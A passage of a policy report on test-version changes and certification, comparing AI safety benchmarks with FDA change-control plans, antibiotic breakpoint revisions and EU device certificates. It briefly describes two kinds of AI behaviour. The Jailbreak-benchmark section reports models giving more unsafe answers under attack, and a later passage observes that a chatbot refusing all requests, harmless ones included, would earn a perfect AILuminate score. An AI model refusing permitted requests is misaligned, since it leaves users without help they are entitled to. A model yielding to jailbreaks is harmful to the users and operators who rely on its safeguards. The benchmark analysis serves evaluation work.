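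Other organisations also retire tests. A leaderboard on Scale AI's *Chinese* page is labelled "Deprecated (as of March 2025)", and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 14 "legacy" evaluations, including FrontierCode 1.1 and Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose successors are in its current index. These labels are on the testers' own websites, whereas MLCommons also requires developers to label old results in their own publications, where buyers are more likely to see them.

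To enforce this, MLCommons relies on technical checks, periodic declarations from developers and its trademark. It can restrict a developer's use of the AILuminate name, correct the record in public or ban a system permanently, even for an accidental breach. But it cannot make developers take the new test. The results page lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose providers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to leave out the results. A developer who expects a worse grade on the next version could do the same, and buyers would then have only an obsolete result.

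These policies set no notice period before a version becomes obsolete and no transition period. That may be acceptable for a voluntary benchmark. But if a certificate depended on the result, its holder could lose it without warning because of a change unrelated to the product, such as the addition of another language. "Obsolete" means only that nobody should rely on the old result, not that the system has failed, so a regulator would still have to decide whether the product can stay on sale until someone tests it again.

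### Converting scores from one version to the next

MLCommons doesn't allow comparisons between versions, but a regulator with certificates on two versions will need some way to compare them. One option is linking, which means converting scores on one suite version into scores on another by running the same systems on both. Examiners do something similar when they compare results from different years' papers. The simplest formula is

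y = m2 + (s2/s1)(x − m1)

Here x is a score on the old version and y is the matching score on the new one. The systems' scores have averages m1 and m2 on the old and new versions, and standard deviations s1 and s2, which measure how far scores typically lie from the average.

Suppose higher scores are better and the old pass mark was 92. The systems averaged 90 with a spread of 4 on the old version, and they average 78 with a spread of 8 on the new one. The old pass mark was 2 points above the average, which is half the old spread. Half the new spread is 4 points, so the new pass mark is 78 + 4 = 82.

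A regulator that kept the pass mark at 92 would unintentionally make the standard much stricter, because 92 on the new version corresponds to 97 on the old one. Lowering the pass mark by 12 points to 80, to match the fall in the average, would make the standard slightly too lenient, because 80 on the new version corresponds to 91 on the old one.

The result depends heavily on which systems the regulator uses. Suppose the old prompts had leaked and raised every system's old score by 4 points. Without the leak, the old average would have been 86, and the formula would have turned 92 into 90. With the leak, the formula turns 92 into 82, so the pass mark for systems tested on fresh prompts would be 8 points too low. Small samples are a problem too. If a regulator links the versions with only eight systems, one system that scores 16 points lower than expected on the new version lowers the new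 average by 2 points and changes the spread as well.

Converting the pass mark is also harder when scores are near the maximum, which is common on safety benchmarks because most chatbots respond safely to nearly every prompt. If the old scores had a spread of only 0.5 and the new ones a spread of 8, one old point would convert to 16 new ones, so a few evaluator errors could move the converted pass mark a long way.

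### New kinds of attack

The formula uses only averages and spreads, so it produces an answer even when the two versions measure different things. The table shows four invented systems and two possible new versions. All the numbers fit the example above, so the converted pass mark is 82 in both cases.

| System | Old version | New version, harder prompts | New version, different attack |
|---|---|---|---|
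| A | 86 | 70 | 86 |
| B | 86 | 70 | 70 |
| C | 94 | 86 | 70 |
| D | 94 | 86 | 86 |

With harder prompts of the same kind, C and D pass both versions, and the conversion works perfectly. With the different attack, A and D pass the new version, whereas C and D passed the old one, and old scores don't predict new ones. The pass mark of 82 is calculated in the same way but has no connection with the old standard. Before using the formula, a regulator therefore has to check that systems that do well on one version also tend to do well on the other.

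For the Jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues ran eight open-weight systems on the same 264 prompts with and without attacks, and scored the responses in the same way. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% on average, or about 7.6 points. The average rise was about 21 points for the three smaller systems. For the five larger ones, these figures imply an average change close to zero, and three of them gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. A regulator who predicted a smaller system's rate under attack by adding 7.6 points to its ordinary rate would therefore be about 13 points too low on average.

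Eight systems are too few to conclude that size explains the difference, as Maple and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that language models acting as judges tend to mistake safe responses for unsafe ones. Some systems may have refused the rewritten prompts only because they looked like jailbreaks, and others may not have understood them. Still, errors this large would make scores on ordinary prompts useless for predicting scores under attack in certification. PRISM Eval's preliminary results suggest the same, since techniques that worked on one system were often less effective on others.

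Even results from the two versions of the Jailbreak benchmark are hard to compare. In the draft version, MLCommons found that none of 39 models did as well under attack as on the ordinary safety test, while in version 1.0 three of eight did better under attack. The systems may have improved, or the new prompts and attacks may have affected the result. Because MLCommons removed the systems' names from the draft results, outsiders cannot compare the scores of any systems that were tested on both versions.

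A new version can also measure something new without adding an attack. AILuminate counts harmful responses but not refusals of harmless requests, so a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines scores for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. If AILuminate made the same change, that chatbot's score would fall sharply, and no formula based on its old score could have predicted the drop. Artificial Analysis plans later versions of its index with less clear-cut harms and more sophisticated attacks, which will raise the same problem.

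In these cases someone has to choose a new pass mark. The choice is easier if the new material has its own score, as it does with the Resilience Gap. In the face-identification example, the 5% limit can stay in place for the old spoofing attempts, and only the new kind needs a new limit. Test results can show the regulator what limit today's systems can meet, but not how often it is acceptable to let in a stranger wearing the new kind of mask.

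## US medical AI: changes approved in advance

Under AILuminate's rules, a company that repairs a graded chatbot has to present it as untested. US law has long treated medical devices similarly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a particular version of a device, and a manufacturer that wants to change it significantly normally has to apply again. For AI software, that could mean a new application each time the manufacturer retrains the model. To avoid this, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the tests each must pass. If the FDA approves the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

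Hospitals rely on an FDA authorisation much as they would on a third party's certificate, although it is a regulator's decision and has no expiry date. Most AI devices reach the market through a "510(k)" submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, and a third route, De Novo, is for lower-risk devices that have no predicate. After a 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. After premarket approval, the manufacturer needs further approval even for changes with a less significant effect.

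Manufacturers usually retrain a model to make it more accurate, so retraining often falls under these rules. Without a plan, they have to apply for each improvement or leave hospitals with the older model.

### Section 515C and the FDA's guidance

The FDA proposed these plans in a 2019 discussion paper. Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section applies to all medical devices, not only AI. If a change is consistent with a plan that the FDA has approved or cleared, the manufacturer does not have to submit anything new. The device must keep its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes and require the manufacturer to notify the agency or users if the device does not work as intended.

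Section 515C also keeps the standard for competitors from rising with each update to a device, whereas an AILuminate grade can fall because someone else's model has improved. A company that uses the device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version before any changes under the plan. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

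FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. It has the same title and three-part plan as the December 2024 version. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission.

Manufacturers must follow an authorised plan, although the guidance itself is not binding. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA officials explained that plans are optional and that each is valid only for the version of the device with which it was authorised. A manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan needs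 a new authorisation for both the device and the plan.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists a small number of specific changes. A manufacturer might plan to retrain its model on new data, accept images from another make of scanner, or improve results for a group of patients on whom it had little data. The description should state how often the manufacturer expects to make each change, whether software will make the change automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA mostly excludes new medical uses because it finds their safety hard to judge in advance.

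The modification protocol contains the tests. For each change, it sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. The evaluation section specifies the study design, the measurements, the statistical methods and the acceptance criteria, which are the results the new version must achieve. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. The comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. If each version were allowed to score 3 points lower than the one before, four updates could lower the score by 12 points without any of them failing the test.

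In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests will control the risks. It also has to consider the changes together, since one can affect another. For example, retraining for one group of patients might make the model worse on images from a newly added scanner.

Each plan has a title and version number, which the FDA cites in its authorisation letter, so anyone with access to the plan can find out which tests apply. The FDA also recommends that the device's public summary describe the planned changes, test methods and performance requirements, leaving out trade secrets. The EU AI Act similarly exempts changes planned in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed their description must be. The European Commission has also proposed such plans for medical devices.

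### One update, from retraining to release

After retraining a model, the manufacturer checks whether the description of modifications covers the change. If it does, the manufacturer follows the protocol and compares the results with the acceptance criteria. If the new version meets them, the manufacturer can release it to hospitals. The manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users what has changed and records its analysis in its quality system. The FDA does not review the results before release, and does not intend to re-examine the change when the manufacturer next applies for something else.

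If the plan does not describe a change, the ordinary rules apply, and the manufacturer has to decide whether the change is significant enough for a new submission. If the plan describes the change but the manufacturer has not followed the protocol, it will probably need a new submission, because plans contain only changes that would normally require one.

When a new version misses its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. It may test again if it investigates and finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. A damaged data file might qualify. The manufacturer makes this judgement itself, which leaves some room for abuse. It can also ask the FDA to authorise the new version or a revised plan.

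The older version stays on sale while the manufacturer tests an update. If the update fails, the manufacturer loses the improvement but can still sell the product, so it has less reason to avoid testing than a certificate holder who could lose the certificate.

### An example: the intensive-care monitor

One hypothetical example in the 2024 guidance is intensive-care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms.

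The plan has two acceptance criteria. The false-alarm rate must fall by a statistically significant amount. Sensitivity, the share of real episodes that the software detects, must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. The FDA uses the placeholders y% for the original sensitivity and z% for the margin, but wants real plans to give specific numbers whenever possible.

Suppose y is 90 and z is 3, so the manufacturer has to show that sensitivity is above 87%. It tests the new version on a sample of n episodes and finds a sensitivity of p. A common way to calculate the 95% confidence interval is

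p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The new version passes if the lower end of this interval is above 87%. The table shows the same measured sensitivity in two test sets of different sizes.

| Episodes in test set | Detected | Sensitivity | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 895 | 89.5% | 87.6% to 91.4% | Pass |
| 400 | 358 | 89.5% | 86.5% to 92.5% | Fail |

The smaller test set fails because its results cannot rule out a true sensitivity below 87%. A limit is therefore of little use unless the plan also specifies the size of the test set, and the FDA asks manufacturers how they will choose that size.

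Suppose the manufacturer used 1,000 episodes, and false alarms on the same recordings fell from 400 to 300, a far larger drop than chance would explain. The new version meets both criteria, so the manufacturer can release it without a new submission.

In the FDA's second scenario, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before, but it can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this. The software may well have become more useful, but the manufacturer needs a new submission because the plan contains no agreed method for testing predictions.

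### Which parts of the test can change

The test data can change. The FDA expects manufacturers to collect new data, and asks how they will keep their data sets relevant as equipment, clinical practice and patients change. A plan should explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data, and when the manufacturer will remove obsolete records. A monitor that the FDA authorised in 2026 can therefore be tested on data from patients in 2030, as long as the manufacturer selects that data according to the plan.

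However, the new data may be easier or harder than the old data. If the new patients have more obvious symptoms, the same model will detect more episodes. The manufacturer can check for this by also running the original version on the new data. Linking two versions of a benchmark works the same way, but this check uses only one system, so it can reveal a change in difficulty but not whether other devices would be affected equally.

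Reusing test data is harder to control. Developers should have no access to the test data while they build the model, but they can still learn about the data from repeated results. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this but sets no maximum number of uses. A model can also pass by luck. Suppose a manufacturer trains ten new models, none better than the original, and each has a 5% chance of appearing better. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Recording failures helps because an inspector can then see how many attempts came before the success.

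An update can have different acceptance criteria from the original device, but only if the manufacturer justifies them in the plan from the start. Changing the criteria later changes the protocol, which generally requires a new submission. For a 510(k) device, a "special 510(k)" may be enough if well-established methods exist for evaluating the change. The FDA intends to focus its review on what is new.

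The same applies to the reference standard, the set of correct answers used to score the device, such as diagnoses from a panel of doctors. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows. But it has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new submission.

### When the test changes but the device does not

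A plan applies only when the manufacturer changes the device. Suppose doctors adopt a broader definition of instability and researchers publish a new test set based on it. The monitor has not changed, so there is no modification to assess. The manufacturer can leave a planned update unused without breaching its plan, and hospitals may never learn how the monitor performs under the new definition.

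The plan requires the manufacturer to use the old definition if it retrains the model. The manufacturer can also run the new test and publish the result, but it cannot substitute that result for the agreed criteria. Adopting the new definition would require a new submission, which gives the manufacturer a reason to keep the old one.

There is a good case for this rigidity. A manufacturer that could choose its test after seeing the results would be tempted to choose one it had passed. Fixed criteria also give manufacturers legal certainty.

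A plan would still be of some use for the face-identification system in the earlier example, where 20% of the new spoofing attempts succeeded. If the plan allowed retraining against new kinds of attack, the maker could release a repair as soon as it passed the agreed tests. But if those tests came from version 1 of the suite, they would show only that the repair had not weakened the system against the old attacks, and buyers would have to rely on the maker's claim that it stopped the new ones.

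Regulators could ask for plans that also cover changes to the test. A plan might name the organisation whose new versions count, the time allowed for adopting them and the method for setting the new pass mark. This is easiest when the form of the change is predictable, as with the revised thresholds for antibiotic susceptibility tests, which manufacturers already adopt under such plans. For new kinds of attack, a maker could accept the same limit for each, say 5%, but it would commit to that limit without knowing how difficult the next one will be.

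### Few devices have a plan

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had such a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share for 2024 alone, when 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) had plans. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. The two counts are hard to reconcile, because 28 plans in one year would be about two thirds of all the plans Dabek and colleagues found over three years. The samples clearly differ, but in both, most manufacturers had no plan.

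Dabek and colleagues conclude that unidentified barriers are holding manufacturers back. Part of the reason may be that most of their study period came before the final guidance of December 2024. A manufacturer also has to know its next few changes well enough to write tests for them, which is hard for a company that is still learning how hospitals use its product.

Public information about the plans is incomplete. Dabek and colleagues looked for four elements and found that 90% of the plans publicly reported a list of changes, 83% a protocol, 74% a way of notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. All four were reported for 72% of the plans. The FDA would be unlikely to authorise a plan with no protocol, so the public summaries probably omit elements that the plans contain. A hospital still needs to see the protocol to know which tests an updated device had to pass. Among plans that reported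 a way of notifying users, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 30% on writing to users directly.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original for sensitivity and for specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also had to confirm before release that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

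Reusing the original targets makes sense only if those targets were good. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues studied 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 2.5% of them to registered prospective trials, which set out their methods before following patients over time (HealthDay, 2026). Many devices without such a trial may be accurate, but a plan that reuses the original criteria does not resolve any doubt about whether meeting them helps patients.

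### Measuring performance in use

The FDA has been looking for ways to check devices after release, even when their manufacturers have not changed them. In January 2025 it published a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, the draft covers monitoring plans for detecting data drift, which occurs when a device's patients or images begin to differ from those used to develop it.

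On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, according to the lawyer Linda Malek. The topics included performance measures, sources of data, and the events that should trigger a response, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. The triggers matter most when tests change, because the FDA could in principle treat a new clinical definition or a newly discovered weakness as a trigger.

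An FDA discussion paper of 18 August 2026 goes further, though only for devices that use generative AI. It contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance, according to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards.

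Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists three forms of monitoring: repeating benchmarks periodically, having independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift. The repeated benchmarks would use the thresholds from before the device went on sale, so they could show that the device had become worse, but not that the old threshold had become too lenient. The clinicians' reviews are more promising for detecting a lenient threshold, because a doctor can notice a harmful answer that no benchmark item covers. The FDA also asks about updates to foundation models from other companies.

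Some manufacturers may use language models to judge other models' answers, which adds another part of the test that can change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. It proposes that when a judge has selected an update, the manufacturer should document an independent clinical evaluation under the modification protocol. Without one, a new version of the judge could change which updates pass, even if the plan, the test data and the acceptance criteria stayed the same.

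## Antibiotic susceptibility tests: thresholds revised after clearance

The maker of an authorised intensive-care monitor can ignore a new clinical definition, because US rules on change mostly cover changes to the device. Antibiotic susceptibility tests are an exception. Hospital laboratories use them to identify which drugs should work against a patient's infection, and experts revise the threshold between "susceptible" and "resistant" as bacteria evolve and new evidence comes in. A device that still measures accurately can therefore give doctors the wrong answer if it uses an outdated threshold.

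### One measurement, two answers

The laboratory exposes the patient's bacteria to a series of drug concentrations, each double the last. The lowest concentration that stops growth is the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC), measured in micrograms per millilitre. The device compares the MIC with thresholds called breakpoints to classify the bacteria. "Susceptible" means the recommended dose will probably work, and "resistant" means it probably won't.

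In 2010 the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), a US standards body, lowered the carbapenem breakpoints for Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. Carbapenems are antibiotics used against serious infections. The table shows the effect of the change for meropenem, one of the carbapenems.

| MIC of meropenem | Before 2010 | Since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | Susceptible | Susceptible |
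| 2 | Susceptible | Intermediate |
| 4 | Susceptible | Resistant |
| 8 | Intermediate | Resistant |
| 16 or more | Resistant | Resistant |

At an MIC of 4, the answer went straight from susceptible to resistant, although neither the bacteria nor the device had changed.

*Raising the Bar* (Simner, Rauch and colleagues, 2022) gives CLSI's reasons for several revisions. CLSI lowered the meropenem breakpoint mainly because some bacteria had acquired carbapenemases, enzymes that break down carbapenems such as meropenem. It lowered the ciprofloxacin breakpoint in 2019 because new data on how the body handles the drug showed that the old one was too high. The meropenem change is like updating a test after a new kind of spoofing attack appears, while the ciprofloxacin change is like correcting a test that missed something from the start.

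### The old route through drug labels

Breakpoints used to be part of each drug's labelling. When CLSI revised one, the drug's manufacturer had to update the label, and device manufacturers updated their software only after that. FDA calls this process inefficient because it involved hundreds of drug and device products. A device manufacturer normally also needed a new 510(k) clearance, because a different breakpoint can significantly affect safety.

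CLSI's new carbapenem breakpoints took 32 to 42 months, depending on the drug, to reach device manufacturers through the FDA, according to *Impact of Delays between Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute and Food and Drug Administration* (Bartsch, Huang and colleagues, 2016). A device must use the FDA's current breakpoints when it is first cleared, but its manufacturer does not have to adopt later ones.

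Humphries and Simner (2025), in *Major updates to FDA-recognized Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute breakpoints*, explain that a company that updated an older device lost the right to market it for any combination of drug and bacterium that had no FDA breakpoint.

In *Evaluation of MicroScan and VITEK 2 systems for susceptibility testing of Enterobacterales*, Richter, Dominguez and colleagues (2025) tested two widely used devices whose software still contained the pre-2010 breakpoints for meropenem. They ran 200 stored bacterial samples and applied the newer breakpoints themselves. For meropenem, each device agreed with the reference method on 99.5% of the samples. The devices could measure well enough, and only the breakpoints in their software were out of date. One of the manufacturers, bioMérieux, took part in the study.

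### How long laboratories kept the old values

Several surveys asked US hospitals or laboratories which carbapenem breakpoints they used. *Trends in resistant Enterobacteriaceae and Acinetobacter species in hospitalized patients* cites the earliest. *Public Health Efforts Can Impact Adoption of Current Susceptibility Breakpoints* (McKinnell, Bhaurla and colleagues, 2019) reports the California figure. *The Practical Problem With Carbapenem Testing and Reporting Accurate Bacterial Susceptibilities* reports a national survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The 2019 figure, from Simner and colleagues, is for meropenem.

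| Year | Respondents | Still using old carbapenem breakpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 25 community hospitals | 80% |
| 2015 | Hospital laboratories in California | 28% |
| 2016 | Almost 5,000 hospitals | 23% |
| 2019 | 982 laboratories | 38% |

The increase after 2016 probably reflects different samples, not laboratories going back to old values. *Uptake of Revised CLSI Breakpoints and Potential Impact among Hospitals* (Nkwata, England and colleagues, 2024), a later CDC analysis of 741 hospitals, found that adoption of six revisions ranged from 75% to 93% by 2022. Even so, a substantial minority of laboratories were still using obsolete values nine years after the carbapenem revision.

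Use of the current meropenem breakpoint varied widely by device. In 2019, 88% of US laboratories with a Phoenix device used it, compared with 63% for Vitek 2 and 56% for MicroScan. When Simner and colleagues asked laboratories why they had not updated, about half of the reasons concerned the manufacturer and about a quarter concerned a lack of resources for checking the new values. Of the laboratories, 13% didn't know they needed to update.

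In 2017 the Los Angeles County health department visited 41 hospitals that had reported using old carbapenem breakpoints, and found that seven had since updated. At 27 of the other 34, staff assumed that their instruments already used current breakpoints. The department provided instructions, sample bacteria and technical support for a year, after which 16 of the 34 had updated, though all 34 were accredited throughout. The check required before updating usually takes only 30 to 40 samples, but many laboratories were short of staff or couldn't get their computer systems changed.

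### The modelled cost of the delay

Bartsch and colleagues estimated how much the delay helped resistant bacteria spread. They simulated patients moving among 102 hospitals and nursing homes in Orange County, California. Hospitals in the model tested patients transferred from other facilities and isolated known carriers, which the researchers assumed would halve transmission. Tests using the old breakpoints identified 76.3% of resistant bacteria. The new breakpoints raised this to 90.1%, but false alarms also rose from 0.3% to 2.7%.

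| Delay | Additional carriers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 264 | −31 to 559 |
| 1.5 years | 618 | 163 to 1,073 |
| 2.5 years | 1,821 | 1,010 to 2,632 |
| 5 years | 8,498 | 6,560 to 10,435 |

Other results in the paper make the effect look much smaller. After two and a half years, 2.05% of patients were carriers with the old breakpoints and 2.01% with the new ones. Bartsch and colleagues also equate the 1,821 additional carriers with an average of only 31 transmissions. The 1,821 figure is a running total that may count the same people repeatedly, so quoting it as new cases is risky.

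The paper recommends keeping delays below 1.5 years because the increase in carriers was not statistically significant for shorter delays. That is a weak reason to consider a one-year delay harmless, since the model's best estimate was 264 additional carriers. The model also leaves out the most direct harm, which is that doctors may prescribe a drug that doesn't work.

### A public list, update plans and a deadline

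The 21st Century Cures Act, signed on 13 December 2016, took breakpoints out of drug labels. It requires the FDA to list current breakpoints on a public web page and evaluate new or updated standards at least every six months. The FDA can accept a standard in whole or in part, or set its own values. It must also publish each year's changes together and invite comments. The FDA opened the page in December 2017, and drug manufacturers had a year to replace the breakpoints in their labels with a reference to the page.

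The Act also requires the standards body to manage conflicts of interest, hold open meetings and allow its standards to be made public. The last requirement avoids the kind of dispute over access that reached the EU's Court of Justice.

FDA's *Antimicrobial Susceptibility Test (AST) System Devices* (2023) recommends that manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan for new breakpoints in their 510(k) submissions. When the FDA lists a new breakpoint, the manufacturer uses it to recategorize the MICs in the clinical data that the agency has already reviewed. If the device still meets the performance criteria in the plan and the data include enough resistant samples, the manufacturer can update the labelling without another clearance. It may also use the plan for its older devices if they have the same technology and intended use.

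The new breakpoint must match the FDA's and lie within the concentration range that the agency cleared for the device. The MicroScan panel in Richter and colleagues' study, for example, could not report a cefotaxime MIC below 2, so a laboratory could not use it to apply the current breakpoint of 1.

A private accreditor, the College of American Pathologists (CAP), sets the deadline for laboratories. In September 2021 it added a requirement to use current breakpoints, effective from 1 January 2024, according to its *Maintaining Current Breakpoints for Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing*. Newitt (2023) reports that US laboratories have three years from the date the FDA publishes a change to adopt it. CAP also told laboratories to document which breakpoints they were using, including those in their electronic records. CLSI's *AST News Update June 2022* (2022) describes that duty as already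 in effect.

| Who | What they must do after CLSI revises a breakpoint | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Evaluate the new standard and publish a decision | Reviews at least every six months |
| Drug manufacturer | Nothing, because the label refers to the web page | None |
| Maker of a device already on sale | Nothing, although the FDA encourages an update | None |
| Maker seeking a new clearance | Use the FDA's current breakpoints | At submission |
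| CAP-accredited US laboratory | Replace the obsolete breakpoint | Three years after the FDA publishes the change |

For carbapenems, the deadline arrived about fourteen years after CLSI's revision. The surveys cited above were done before the deadline, so they cannot show whether it has worked. The rules also bind only the laboratories, not the manufacturers that many of them depend on. Some manufacturers are acting anyway. In 2023 bioMérieux introduced a smaller range of test cards that will eventually force US laboratories to stop using cards with obsolete breakpoints.

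### When two values are current

The web page did not end the delays, because the FDA and CLSI often disagreed. According to Humphries and Simner, the two organizations had more than 100 differences in 2024. Sometimes CLSI had based a breakpoint on a higher dose than the FDA had approved, and sometimes the FDA wanted clinical data that did not exist.

In April 2023, for example, the FDA declined to accept CLSI's new breakpoints for three older antibiotics, amikacin, gentamicin and tobramycin. It reversed most of that decision on 22 October 2025, according to FDA's *Notices of Updates*. Between those dates, laboratories could use either set of breakpoints, according to CLSI's *Breakpoint Implementation Toolkit*, but manufacturers seeking clearance had to use the FDA's. CAP counts its three years from the FDA's decision, so laboratories have until October 2028 to adopt breakpoints that CLSI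 published in 2023.

In January 2025 the FDA stopped listing every breakpoint it accepted and began accepting whole CLSI standards, listing only the exceptions. It still has to approve each new edition. On 5 February 2026 it accepted the 36th edition of CLSI's main standard for bacteria and stopped recognising the 35th the same day. Laboratories can cope with such an abrupt switch because CAP gives them a separate transition period.

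A second dispute concerned laboratories that update a device themselves. Under a 2024 FDA rule, such an update could turn the device into a "laboratory-developed test" that needed the agency's oversight. Humphries and Simner warned that the rule might discourage updates, especially at laboratories that test samples for other hospitals. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule in March 2025.

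CLSI has also changed its mind about relying on the breakpoint alone. When it lowered the carbapenem breakpoints, it stopped requiring laboratories to test for carbapenemases, because it expected the new values to catch most bacteria that produce them. *The shift from "MIC-Only" back to carbapenemase testing among carbapenem-resistant Enterobacterales* describes CLSI's recent return to testing for the enzymes, since even a well-chosen breakpoint did not give doctors all the information they needed.

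### A register for AI tests

Regulators could adopt the public list almost unchanged. A register for AI would list the accepted versions of each test suite, the date of each decision, the reasons for it and the date by which users must stop relying on older versions. A harmonised standard could refer to the register instead of naming a dated suite version or "the latest version", so that a public authority would review each version before it could be used for certification.

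The register should list products as well as tests. Simner and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by the US Government Accountability Office that the FDA had limited knowledge of which breakpoints its cleared devices used. A hospital could look up the current breakpoint but could not look up whether its own device used it. For AI, each product's entry could show which version of the test suite the product was certified against.

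Users need duties too, because they may wrongly assume that a certified product is up to date, as most of the laboratories in Los Angeles did. A company that runs an office building could be required to check the register every six months and record which version of the test its face-identification system had passed. A laboratory can often enter a new breakpoint itself or send samples elsewhere, but the company cannot retrain its system. It could only post a guard at the door or stop using the system, so the maker would need a deadline as well.

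Only some changes to AI tests allow old data to be re-analysed this easily. A breakpoint is one number, so a recorded MIC can be compared with any revised breakpoint. An AI certificate that records raw results allows the same comparison when only the pass mark changes. If a regulator lowered the limit for spoofing from 5% to 2%, the certificate would show that a system with a recorded rate of 3% no longer met it. But a test suite may have thousands of items, and when new ones are added, someone has to run the system again because stored results cannot show how it would respond to them.

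Raw results are also needed to follow trends. *Breakpoint drift* (2025) describes how new breakpoints alone can raise the reported rate of resistance, which is why Nkwata and colleagues want hospitals to report MICs as well as categories.

AI companies would also have more reason than device manufacturers to resist a stricter test, because their own systems could fail it. Breakpoints are used to classify bacteria, not to assess the device, so a manufacturer can usually adopt a stricter one without losing the product. Many device manufacturers were slow to adopt new breakpoints even without that risk.

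A three-year transition period would also be far too long for many AI tests. The meropenem breakpoint has stayed the same since 2010, whereas OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after four and a half months. Before the transition ended, an AI company could be relying on a test suite several versions out of date.

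## EU medical devices: replacing five-year expiry with periodic review

A US clearance for an antibiotic susceptibility device has no expiry date, so nobody had to re-examine older devices when the breakpoints changed. In the EU, a notified body's certificate for a medical device lasts at most five years, and the manufacturer must pass a re-assessment to renew it. The European Commission wants to replace this limit with periodic reviews by notified bodies. Certifiers of AI face the same choice between a fixed end date and recurring reviews, though most of these devices contain no AI.

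### How certificates expire now

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021, and a parallel regulation for laboratory tests, such as HIV tests, since May 2022. Both sort devices into four risk classes. Manufacturers of the simplest devices mostly do their own assessments, while all other devices need a certificate from a notified body. After certification, the notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years. It can renew a certificate any number of times, for up to five years each time.

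How closely a notified body examines a device depends on the device's risk class. For the riskiest devices, such as heart valves, it assesses the technical documentation of each one. When the certificate for such a device comes up for renewal, the manufacturer must summarise what has changed. Annex VII of the MDR requires this summary to cover new harmonised standards and "changes in test methods", among other things, whereas the EU AI Act has no equally explicit requirement.

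AI software that helps with diagnosis is usually in one of the two middle classes, where the certificate covers the manufacturer's quality management system. The notified body reads the technical documentation for only a sample of these devices. A program outside the sample could go through a renewal without the notified body checking which test it had passed.

### Deadlines that kept moving

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) summarises an evaluation of both regulations. The evaluators found that the rules have made devices safer, but at a high and often disproportionate cost. Certification is slow and hard to predict, and notified bodies apply the rules differently. Some innovative and niche devices have become harder to get as a result. About 90% of Europe's 38,000 medical technology companies are small or medium-sized,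 and many struggle with the cost.

Devices already on sale under older EU directives also needed new certificates, but there were too few notified bodies to issue them, so legislators postponed the deadlines. The European Commission's *Cost savings* (2025), a staff paper published with the proposal, gives the current dates under the MDR as December 2027 for high-risk devices and December 2028 for medium-risk ones. Legislators have extended the deadlines for laboratory tests twice, and the last of these is now December 2029.

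A five-year certificate issued under the old rules in mid-2018 may cover a medium-risk device until the end of 2028, more than ten years later. This extension requires, among other conditions, that the manufacturer not significantly change the design, so it also discourages improvements.

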